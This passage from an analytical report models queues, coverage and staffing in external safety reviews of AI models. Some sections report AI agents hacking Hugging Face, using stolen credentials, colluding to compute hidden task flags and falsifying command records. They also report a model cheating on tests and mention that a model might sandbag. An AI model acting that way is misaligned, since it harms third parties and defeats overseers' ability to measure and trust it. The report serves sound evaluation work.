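Each of the first two changes roughly halves the time a model spends in the system, because it nearly doubles the team's spare time, from 10% to 19%. Shorter reviews reduce that time slightly more than fewer submissions do, because the number of models in the queue is the same in both cases but each review takes 9 days instead of 10. The calculation for fewer submissions does not account for the effect on safety, which depends on whether the models no longer submitted needed a review.

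With a second team, the average falls to 12.5 days, of which 10 are the review itself. The formula for two teams is W = τ/(1 − ρ²), with ρ now 0.45. This formula assumes that all models wait in one queue and go to whichever team is free first. If each team served its own group of developers, the average would be about 18 days, because one team would sometimes be idle while models waited for the other.

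The gains are this large only because the team started close to full capacity. At a utilisation of 0.5, making reviews 10% shorter would reduce the time in the system from 20 days to about 16. A review team should therefore measure its utilisation before choosing a remedy. If models wait a long time for a team with plenty of free days, the more likely causes are a scarce specialist, submissions that arrive in bunches, or reviews that vary widely in length.

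### Clearing the models already waiting

The figures so far show how long models take on average over the long run. A manager with eight models waiting today needs to know when that backlog will be gone. The team can finish 0.1 models a day and receives 0.09, so it has spare capacity of 0.01 models a day, enough to clear one model from the backlog every 100 days. Clearing all eight would take about 800 days.

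If capacity rose by a fifth, to 0.12 models a day, the spare capacity would triple to 0.03 and the team would clear the eight models in about 267 days. Making reviews 10% shorter would clear them in about 380 days, 10% fewer submissions in about 420, and a second team in about 73. If all reviews were the same length, clearing the backlog would still take about 800 days, because the team would finish no more models per day. That change would shorten the wait in the long run by preventing some future queues.

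Borrowing a second team for two or three months would probably clear the backlog. But if that team then left and nothing else changed, utilisation would return to 0.9 and the queue would eventually grow back to an average of eight. Temporary help suits a backlog with a temporary cause, such as an unusual rush of submissions. If the cause is permanent, the reviewer has to change the rate at which work arrives or the rate at which it is completed.

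A permanent improvement can also look like a failure at first. Three months after the team made its reviews 10% shorter, most of the old queue would still be there, and the models leaving it would have waited far longer than the 47 days the formula predicts. A smaller backlog is equally weak evidence of success, since a few months with fewer submissions can shrink it without any change in how the team works. Publishing the number of submissions and finished reviews alongside the backlog would help readers distinguish a lasting improvement from a temporary drop in submissions.

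### Releasing models while the team is busy

All of these calculations assume that every model must wait for its review before release. If developers instead release a model without review whenever the team is busy at submission, no model ever waits, and the backlog of unstarted reviews is always zero.

Under this rule, 47% of models go out unreviewed. This figure comes from Erlang's loss formula, which the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out for telephone calls that found every line in use. For one team, the share that misses review is:

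B = a/(1 + a)

Here a is inflow multiplied by service time, or 0.9, so B is 0.9 ÷ (1 + 0.9), or about 0.47. The team starts a review only when a model arrives while the team is free, and in the long run it must finish as many reviews as it starts. The rates of starting and finishing are equal when the team is busy about 47% of the time. Because models arrive at random, about 47% of them arrive while the team is busy.

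With two teams, a model misses its review only if both are busy. The formula then becomes B = (a²/2)/(1 + a + a²/2), which gives about 18%. A third team would cut that to about 5%. The formula assumes random arrivals and that an unreviewed model does not come back later, but it works for any pattern of review lengths.

The remedies that worked well under the gate do much less here. Making reviews 10% shorter or cutting submissions by 10% lowers the unreviewed share only from 47% to 45%. Making all reviews the same length does not change the share. A reviewer therefore has to know how developers tie release to review before choosing a remedy.

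The team would also be idle 53% of the time, even though nearly half the models were going out without a review. The idle time alone could wrongly suggest that there were too many reviewers. Using it to review models after release could make coverage worse. If the team eventually reviewed every model and never interrupted a review, it would be busy 90% of the time and would be free before release for only 10% of new models. It could avoid this by pausing any after-release review when a new model arrived.

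### Reporting waiting time, coverage and depth together

A team can also shorten the queue by doing less work on each model. If the team in this example cut its average review from 10 days of work to 5, the time in the system would fall from 100 days to 9. Halving every review would reduce that time more than hiring a second team would. The next table shows why readers can't tell a real improvement from a cut in scrutiny by looking only at waiting time.

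| Arrangement | Average time in the system for reviewed models | Coverage (full review before release) | Average work per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, one team | 100 days | 100% | 10 days |
| Gate, two teams | 12.5 days | 100% | 10 days |
| Gate, one team, reviews cut in half | 9 days | 0% | 5 days |
| Release if the team is busy, one team | 10 days | 53% | 10 days |
| Release if both teams are busy, two teams | 10 days | 82% | 10 days |

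Reviewers may check less without anyone deciding that they should. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who chooses which AI-written drafts to check, weighing the harm from a missed error against the delay that checking causes to the rest of the queue. The reviewer checks a draft only if the chance of an error is above θ/(κK), where θ is the harm from that delay per hour of checking, κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk, and K is the loss if an error gets through. As the queue grows, θ rises and the reviewer checks fewer drafts.

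In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculations, risky drafts become more common, and the resulting congestion raises the threshold for checking a draft from about an 11% chance of an error to 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of an error would be checked under the lower threshold but not the higher one. The numbers are illustrative, and safety reviewers may behave differently, especially if they must complete a fixed list of tests. But if they do respond this way, they will handle part of an overload by reviewing less thoroughly, and the waiting time will understate the overload.

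For these reasons, a reviewer that publishes its waiting time should also publish its coverage and depth. The following measures would let an outsider check most claims that a backlog has shrunk.

| Measure | What to publish for each period | Problem it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow | Requests received, refused and withdrawn | A queue that is short because the reviewer turns models away |
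| Backlog | Models open at the start and end, and how long each has waited | Old cases missing from the average |
| Time | Median and slowest tenth, with the reviewer's and developer's days separate | Blame on the wrong side |
| Utilisation | Share of time in use for the scarcest specialists | A shortage hidden by idle colleagues |
| Coverage | Models released, and how many had a full review first | Models released without waiting |
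| Depth | Planned tests completed, expert hours, limits on use, and whether the reviewer tested the released version | Shorter reviews under the same name |

Depth is the hardest of these to measure. Days of access are a poor substitute, because experts may spend only a small part of them with the model, as in SecureBio's review of GPT-5.5. A reviewer can measure depth better by listing what a full review includes before the period begins, then reporting how much of the list it finished for each model. It would also have to report any change to the list, because dropping the slowest test would improve every other number in the table.

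Reviewers need developers' help to measure coverage. A reviewer knows which models it received, but it may never hear about models released without a review request. Only the developer has the full list of models it put into use, including those used only inside the company, so a reviewer's own records can show 100% coverage when the true figure is much lower.

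## Doing each review faster

A faster review can mean a shorter wait between the developer's request and the sign-off, or fewer days of work for the reviewers. Only reducing the reviewers' work lets a team finish more models in a year. Several common shortcuts shorten the developer's wait without reducing that work, and testing early checkpoints usually adds to it.

### Settling contracts and access in advance

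In the invented record above, the two sides took 14 days to agree a contract, and the developer took another 7 to provide working access. A standing agreement covering every new model could save most of those 21 days, but each model would still wait as long for its turn because the team would be as busy as before. Reviewers who work to a fixed window gain more. In a two-week window, starting on the first morning instead of the third gives them ten working days for testing instead of eight.

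Much of the preparation is the same from one model to the next. Under the usual terms OpenAI describes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers sign a nondisclosure agreement, can take payment or free use of the model, and submit whatever they want to publish for approval. Some tests need more sensitive access, such as a version of the model that answers harmful requests, for which OpenAI requires strict security measures. A tester that already has those measures in place can start sooner. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a set-up guide written for outside assessors and updated its answers to an earlier questionnaire, so part of the preparation was already done.

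Terms agreed before anyone has seen the model may turn out to be too narrow. An investigation of an incident in July 2026 nearly ran into this problem. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, investigated on OpenAI's premises. The researchers planned to stay two days but returned twice, for six days in total (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

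The reviewers went back once to find out how OpenAI had put the data together, and again to get a more complete set of transcripts, the step-by-step records of each agent's actions and reasoning. They didn't learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of an agent. OpenAI invited them back each time, but it did not have to. A standing agreement should specify how reviewers can get more time and data when the first results are unclear.

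### Starting on early checkpoints

OpenAI says it has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. The AI Security Institute has suggested going further and testing at intervals, for example when a model in training overtakes the best existing models on general benchmarks. It would test again after release if the developer added new tools or made other significant changes to the system.

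Suppose a full review takes 10 days of work and the reviewers do 7 of them on an early checkpoint. When the final version arrives, they spend 3 days on the remaining tests and 1 day repeating some of the earlier ones. The developer then waits 4 days instead of 10, but the team does 11 days of work. For the invented team, that extra day per model again raises the average time in the system from 100 days to 1,100. Early testing therefore suits a team with spare days and a developer with a fixed release date. A team near capacity should first find out how much repeat work early testing would create.

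How much testing to repeat depends on what changed. Safeguards need a complete retest on the release version, because one wrong setting can disable them. To check the model's abilities, a reviewer could rerun a sample of tasks and repeat the whole set only if the scores have changed.

A small sample will miss moderate changes, however. If a model solves about half of 100 tasks, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points between two versions of equal ability. A reviewer that treated only larger gaps as real would miss a true improvement of 10 points about 70% of the time. With 400 tasks, the margin shrinks to about 7 points and the reviewer would miss the same improvement about 20% of the time. (These figures treat all the runs as independent. Comparing the two versions task by task can narrow the margin.)

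The developer can help by listing what it did to the model between the two checkpoints. If it only trained the model to give shorter answers, repeating a sample of the tests may be enough. Further training on hacking tasks would justify repeating every cyber test.

### Running tests in parallel

For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside organisations assess several risks, including long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. When separate teams run such assessments at the same time, the review takes only as long as the slowest one, although the total amount of work stays the same.

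The AI Security Institute described a different arrangement with three tiers of tests. The first tier is light automated testing. Concerning or surprising results trigger the second, a standard assessment with some manual work. Large jumps in ability or further concerns trigger the third and deepest, which involves full expert probing.

Whether to run the review tiers in sequence or in parallel depends on how scarce the experts are. If the tiers took two, two and four weeks, a model that needed all three would take eight weeks in sequence and four in parallel. But if only one model in five needed the four-week expert tier, running all the tiers in parallel would use 20 weeks of expert time on five models, compared with 4 weeks in sequence. If experts were the bottleneck, running the tiers in parallel would therefore lengthen the queue.

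Parallel teams also have less chance to learn from each other. If the cyber team finds a way around the safeguards on the last day, the biology team has no time to try it. The teams may also have to share one capped connection to the model, which would reduce the time saved.

Reviewers who run many tests in parallel need to check that the runs really are separate. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each supposedly isolated from the others. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the hidden flag for any task without doing the hacking that the task was meant to test. An agent that used this method would have got a perfect score, but that score would have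 been little evidence of its own hacking ability.

### Automating test runs and scoring

Automation saves the most time when reviewers run the same test on many models. Experts write the questions and a marking guide once, a program runs the test, and a language model grades the answers. The AI Security Institute uses this method for open-ended questions and calibrates its automatic graders against scores from human experts. It also built Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, which other reviewers can use instead of writing their own.

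The institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. These tests do not reflect how people use a model, and graders make mistakes. Expert probing gives deeper insight but covers less, and the institute usually tried each scenario only once. Replacing either method with the other would therefore change what the review can find as well as how long it takes.

Automatic scoring also depends on a clear rule for what counts as success. This mattered when METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software,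 and the time-horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Faster computers would not have helped much, since more runs can narrow a confidence interval without showing which row is right. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

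A reviewer can reduce this problem by testing the tasks for loopholes before the window opens and deciding in advance how to score cheating. Some human reading will still be necessary, because a new model may find loopholes that earlier models missed.

### Using AI agents to read transcripts

Reading transcripts is slow, so reviewers increasingly have AI agents do it. The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, as well as the messages, so they had little choice but to use agents. The agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, looked for patterns and picked out passages for people to check. The investigators estimate that the investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

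The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people then had to understand and check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

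The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the transcript, it suggested the first one might have made the behaviour sound too serious. A second opinion from the same model may repeat the first one's mistake, so a different model or a person would be a better check.

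GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice for this job, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. The investigators saw no case of it lying in its analysis but could not rule that out. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because in about 7% of them an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it had run. The investigators found only small trials of this trick, all easy to spot, but a more skilful version could fool both human and AI readers.

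Based on this investigation and earlier work, Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written more useful reports. Nobody could have read all the material by hand for comparison in the time they had, and they say AI help let them understand the incident dramatically faster. Their experience supports using agents to search large collections that would otherwise go unread, but gives less reason to use them on a small set that people can read themselves, such as the 81 transcripts with visible reasoning that METR examined for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

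### Why faster work can lengthen the queue

In Bartolucci and Vivo's example in the previous section, AI help cut the average human time per task to 51 minutes but usually lengthened the wait because of how that time was spread.

A person spends 30 minutes checking each AI draft. In 15% of cases, they miss an error, and correcting it later takes another 140 minutes on average, bringing the average total for those cases to 170 minutes.

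A task that takes twice as long as another causes about four times as much waiting, because about twice as many new tasks arrive while it is under way and each waits about twice as long for it to finish. The average wait therefore depends on the average of the squared task times. In this example, AI help cuts the average time by 15% but raises the average square by about 48%. Only a team close to full capacity gains enough from the shorter average to make up for that increase.

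A team with more work than it can ever finish has to ask first whether AI help would reduce the total enough. Bartolucci and Vivo give the smallest share of tasks, x, that must go through the AI route to stop the queue growing:

x = (λτ − C)/(λ(τ − τₐ))

Here λ is inflow, τ is the human time a task takes by hand, τₐ is the human time it takes with AI help, including later corrections, and C is the team's capacity. Suppose the invented team received 0.105 models a day instead of 0.09. At 10 days each, that is 5% more work than it can do. If AI help cut a review to 8.5 days, the team would have to use it on at least 32% of models to keep up. If later corrections raised that time to 9.8 days, the queue would keep growing even if the team used AI on every model.

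The calculation assumes that errors return to the same team. In a safety review, a missed danger might never come back, or might be discovered only when it causes harm after release. The queue would then look shorter than the formula predicts, but the review would be worse. A team that automates part of its work should therefore measure how often the automated part misses something, as well as the hours it saves.

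### Stopping a test when the answer is clear

Reviewers can save time by stopping a test once further runs could not change the decision. If they only need to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all, they can stop after one genuine success, but showing that it probably can't takes longer.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is:

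(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 20%, the chance of 14 failures in a row is 0.8^14, or about 4.4%. A reviewer who sees 14 failures and no successes can therefore rule out a success rate of 20% or more with 95% confidence. Thirteen failures are not quite enough, because the chance of 13 in a row is about 5.5%. The next table gives the number of failures needed for lower rates. The last column assumes that each run takes eight hours and that the reviewer can do ten runs at a time, day and night.

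| Success rate to rule out | Failures needed, with no success | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 16 hours |
| 10% | 29 | 1 day |
| 5% | 59 | 2 days |
| 2% | 149 | 5 days |
| 1% | 299 | 10 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 days |

The number of runs needed to rule out a low rate is roughly 3 divided by that rate, so halving the rate doubles the testing time. A team that promises an answer in two days is in effect accepting that it cannot rule out a rate much below 5% on this task.

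A 2% success rate can still be serious, because an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Before testing starts, the reviewer should choose the success rate that testing needs to rule out, based on how often someone could repeat the attempt and how much harm one success would do.

The reviewer also has to count every run. If a model succeeds one time in five and the reviewer restarts the count after each success, a streak of 14 failures will eventually appear, after an average of about 109 runs. Restarting is reasonable if the developer has changed the safeguards since the last success, but the report should still mention the earlier successes.

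Repeated failures can have causes unrelated to the model's ability. ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark in the Hugging Face incident, estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, so a model would fail those tasks however often it tried. A reviewer should confirm that each task has a solution before treating failures as reassuring. A model that recognises a test might also fail on purpose every time, in which case 149 failures are no better evidence than 14. Failing 149 times with one prompt rules out a 2% success rate only for that prompt, since a different wording might work much more often.

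The same calculation can show how far to trust an AI agent that reads transcripts. Suppose an agent marks all of 1,300 transcripts as harmless, and people then read a random 149 and agree every time. They can rule out that the agent missed something in 2% or more of the transcripts, which would be 26 or more. But up to 25 harmful transcripts could remain, so the sample is too small if a single one would be enough to block a release.

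Stopping after a quick test carries a similar risk, and the AI Security Institute called it an open question how well its lighter tiers of testing predict the results of the deeper ones. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a dangerous ability, and the quick test flags 8 of them along with 9 of the 90 harmless models. Only 17 models go on to the deep tests, which saves expert time, but two dangerous models are missed. A reviewer could estimate how often this happens by running the deep tests on a small random sample of models that passed the quick one.

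### Reusing another reviewer's results

Reviewers sometimes save time by checking work that somebody else has done. Before releasing gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download and alter, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in areas such as biology and hacking, to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. The company then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the experiments, which needed equipment and skills that few organisations outside the big AI companies have.

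The review still took several weeks, so it mainly saved computing power and specialist work. It led to changes in the final experiments, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. But the assessors relied on material that OpenAI had produced, and a review of methods may miss mistakes in how the company ran a test or recorded the result. Rerunning a small part of the work, chosen by the assessors, would catch some of those mistakes with much less effort than repeating everything.

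METR also relied on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI when its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed. It used them, together with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones in software and research tasks. This was a sensible use of the available evidence, but it made an important part of an outside evaluation depend on the developer's own tests. If a second reviewer had relied on the same scores, its agreement with METR would have added little further evidence.

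Results are easiest to reuse when they describe the same checkpoint, with the same safeguards and limit on computing power. A reviewer cannot tell from a final score alone whether these match, so it also needs the settings and preferably the transcripts.

Contracts can prevent reviewers from sharing results. OpenAI has published sample passages from its agreements with outside testers. They treat the output of an unreleased model, and any work a tester produces with it, as OpenAI's confidential information. Under those terms, a tester would need OpenAI's permission to give its results to another reviewer before release. Other agreements may differ from these samples. A clause in the standing contract naming the reviewers allowed to exchange results would remove this obstacle without making anything public.

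### What deadlines do to quality

A deadline can also speed up a review by making people do less. Researchers have studied this in two fields where decisions are easier to check afterwards than with AI models.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for reviewing new drugs since a 1992 law let it collect fees from drug companies. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the agency approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs. Later, 14% of the first group and 3% of the second had serious safety problems, meaning that they left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most severe kind on a US drug label.

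The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. One of its officials pointed out that it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted that the study had left out four or five black box warnings but said that others were missing from the FDA's records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

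Those percentages are only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so four or five missing warnings matter. The corrected gap is still unlikely to be due to chance. The harder problem is that the two groups may have differed from the start. Drugs with worrying trial results probably take longer to review and cause more trouble later, so the drugs that reach the deadline could have more problems even if the deadline doesn't affect the quality of the review.

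Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tried to deal with this by matching similar drugs, and again found more safety problems with those approved just before a deadline. They suggested that deadlines do the most harm to the last stages of a review, when the agency decides on label warnings and how to manage risks. They also noted that deadlines could still do more good than harm if patients got useful drugs sooner.

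Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this second study had clear errors in its data and ignored obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Neither side was neutral, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist and Carpenter was defending his own work. The drug studies are a reason to watch for harm from deadlines, but they do not establish that deadlines cause it.

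The evidence from patents is stronger because Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, tracked individual US examiners as their time per application changed. A promotion usually cuts that time by 10% to 15%, and the study followed examiners through a series of promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

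In data on 1.4 million applications, patent examiners at a senior grade had a 29% higher grant rate than those at a junior grade, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

Experience may also explain why promoted examiners grant more patents. Written Description (2014), a patent law blog, notes that earlier research by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found that more experienced examiners grant more patents. Promoted examiners have more experience as well as less time per application, so comparing grades cannot separate the two causes. The changes after each promotion are better evidence, because time per application falls all at once while experience builds gradually. The additional patents are also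 weaker, which fits a lack of time better than growing skill.

The default outcome when a reviewer runs out of time probably matters as much as the deadline. The patent office presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner has to grant it unless they find a reason to refuse. Frakes and Wasserman put the average examination at 19 hours and argue that, because of this presumption, examiners who are short of time grant too many patents.

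A fixed review window before an AI release has the same bias, because an unfinished review does not delay the release. Reviewers can reduce the bias by agreeing on a list of tests with the developer beforehand and reporting any they don't finish. They can also keep the last few days free for interpreting results and discussing fixes, the stage that Carpenter and his co-authors thought suffered most at the FDA.

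## Adding reviewers, computing power and access

Reviewing an AI model takes specialists' time, computing power, access to the model, a secure place to work, and test material the model has not seen before. A bigger budget shortens the queue only if it buys more of whichever resource is in short supply.

### Finding the scarce resource

To find the bottleneck, a reviewer can divide its yearly supply of each resource by the amount that one review uses. The smallest result is the most reviews it can finish in a year:

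N = min(Aᵢ/uᵢ)

Aᵢ is the yearly supply of resource i, and uᵢ is the amount one review uses. The figures below are for an invented reviewer that receives 33 models a year.

| Resource | Yearly supply | Use per review | Reviews it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cyber specialists | 600 working days | 15 days | 40 |
| One biologist | 200 working days | 8 days | 25 |
| Computing power | $1.2 million | $30,000 | 40 |
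| Two secure workstations | 500 days | 10 days | 50 |
| New test tasks | 1,800 | 50 | 36 |

Having only one biologist limits this reviewer to 25 reviews a year. It receives 33 requests a year, so its backlog grows by eight annually. Hiring three more cyber specialists would not raise the limit. A second biologist would raise it to 36, the most that the supply of new test tasks allows. Utilisation would then be 33 ÷ 36, or about 0.92, so the queue would stop growing but waits would still be long. Any further money should be spent on writing test tasks, although that would raise the limit only to 40.

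The table leaves out access because a reviewer cannot save it up or transfer it between models, so two spare weeks with one company's model don't help with testing a rival's. A shortage of access appears in each review as planned tests that the reviewer did not have time to run.

A reviewer without such figures can log the reason each time a review stalls. If test runs are waiting for processors while the specialists have nothing to read, computing power is short. If finished transcripts pile up unread, the reviewer needs more specialists. If testers reach a usage cap early each day, as happens when they share a connection, that suggests a lack of access. If every new model gets nearly full marks, the tests are too easy, and more staff time or computing power won't help until somebody writes harder ones.

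These shortages also take different lengths of time to fix. A reviewer with money can rent processors within days or weeks, but recruiting a specialist usually takes months. Only the developer can grant more access, but it could do so in an afternoon and at little cost. Reviewers should therefore ask for more access before they start hiring.

### Access, secure rooms and test material

The kind of access matters as well as its length. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning it writes before answering. A reviewer that can read this reasoning may learn from one run whether a model failed a task or deliberately gave up. Without that reasoning, the reviewer might need dozens of runs to guess.

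Deeper access creates security problems. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that reviewers need to go beyond black-box testing, in which they see only a model's inputs and outputs, and that remote evaluations then need safeguards for both the reviewer and the developer's data. A developer can reduce its own risk by having reviewers work on its premises and use its machines, but then the number of desks and approved computers also limits how many reviews can take place.

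Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators may also need to keep their test sets private. If test questions reach a developer and end up in its training data, later models can score well by remembering the answers, and the reviewer has to write new questions, which reduces its capacity to carry out reviews. The risk is greater when a reviewer runs its own tests on a developer's computers, because the developer may be able to record the questions.

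Private organisations cannot supply all the material that evaluations need. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessment particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified fields, where developers may lack the data or expertise. A private auditor without security clearance would have the same problem. For tests that use classified knowledge of weapons or cyber operations, the main shortage is of government staff.

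### CAISI and UK AISI compared

The two main government reviewers, CAISI and UK AISI, have very different budgets. In November 2026 the Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer had earlier reported that UK AISI had almost six times as much money as CAISI. The ratios differ because Transformer counted about $15 million for CAISI, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both ratios imply a UK AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

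| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million, as implied by the ratios |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Work completed | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models tested by December 2025 |

One model can go through several evaluations, so the two totals in the last row count different things, and neither measures the depth of the work. They therefore do not show that CAISI is more productive. UK AISI also pays for outside research, so dividing its budget by the number of models would overstate what it spends on each test.

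Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. That fits the difference in resources, but it is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because developers choose what to include in a system card and CAISI may have reported problems privately.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of CAISI's parent institute has also been CAISI's acting director.

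In June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the new executive order. CAISI continued to test models internally. The halt was still in force in November, three months after the White House had declared the order's testing framework final, so the original reason no longer explains it well. The number of tests may not have fallen, but reviewers without access to CAISI's unpublished findings can't build on them and may spend scarce days repeating its work.

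In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to The Information, as cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Some people told the Associated Press that the change could give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money, while critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings. The move adds no testers unless it brings new money, and it could reduce testing capacity if the three officials spend more time advising and less time supervising tests.

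Congress has considered a larger budget for CAISI, which received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years up to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the need is closer to $100 million. He withdrew an amendment for that amount, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer gives another reason, a House rule that capped the sum at $20 million, and both reasons may be true. A calculation like the one in the first table, using CAISI's own figures, would help Congress choose between $20 million and $100 million.

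### Why new staff add little at first

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same House hearing that the government struggles to recruit testers because they can easily earn more in the private sector. New recruits also have to learn the tests and the software, and experienced colleagues have to teach them. Fred Brooks described this effect in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), which warns that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

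Suppose six experienced reviewers are busy 90% of the time and take on three recruits. For the first three months, the recruits finish no work of their own, and each takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. For the next three months, each works at half speed and takes up a tenth of a colleague's time. After that, they are as productive as everyone else.

| Months since the recruits started | Capacity, in experienced reviewers | Utilisation, with the same inflow |
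|---|---|---|
| Before they start | 6 | 0.90 |
| 1 to 3 | 5.4 | 1.00 |
| 4 to 6 | 7.2 | 0.75 |
| 7 onwards | 9 | 0.60 |

Increasing this team's staff by half leaves it with no spare time for three months, so the queue grows. The team does not make up the lost work until halfway through the fifth month. With these figures, recruits who start in March would make an April rush of submissions worse. A review organization that expects a busy season needs to hire well before it or borrow people who already know the work.

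The same delay affects Kratsios' proposal to bring talented people into government for temporary "tours of duty". On the figures above, a recruit who stays for 12 months contributes about 6.6 months of experienced work, or 55% of the tour, after subtracting the time colleagues spend teaching. Over 24 months the share rises to about 78%. Short tours may be the only way to attract some specialists, but an office that relies on them needs more staff to do the same work. Each departure from CAISI also removes somebody who could have trained the next recruits.

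### Spreading the work over months

Embedded evaluators are outside reviewers who work at a developer for months, with access to its internal systems. They can do much of their work well before a release, so fewer people are needed in the last few days.

Suppose a full review takes 60 person-days, and three companies each give reviewers a ten-day window in the same fortnight. Each model needs six people for the whole window, so the three reviews need 18 people. If embedded teams had instead done this work over the previous four months, about two people could have covered all three models. They might then have to repeat a quarter of the tests on the final versions. That would take 15 person-days per model, so all three would need 4.5 people in the final fortnight.

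As with early checkpoints, the repeated tests add work. They raise the total from 60 to 75 person-days per model, so embedding suits a reviewer that falls behind when several releases arrive close together, but not one that is short of staff all year.

Embedded staff also spend less time learning how a company works. They would probably have avoided the confusion over an agent's name that the Hugging Face investigators cleared up only on their third visit. Even so, Apollo Research acknowledges that developers have more context on their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly build up. It argues that outside evaluators can gather rare expertise, such as in detecting models that scheme against their developers, and share it among several companies. This only works if many developers give them access.

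For now, embedding people at one company also keeps them from working full-time on anybody else's models. Six people embedded for four months provide about 520 person-days, more than four times what they could provide in a standard 20-day window.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders can examine that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators who are expert in testing the most advanced models and independent of the company under review, which includes holding no shares in it.

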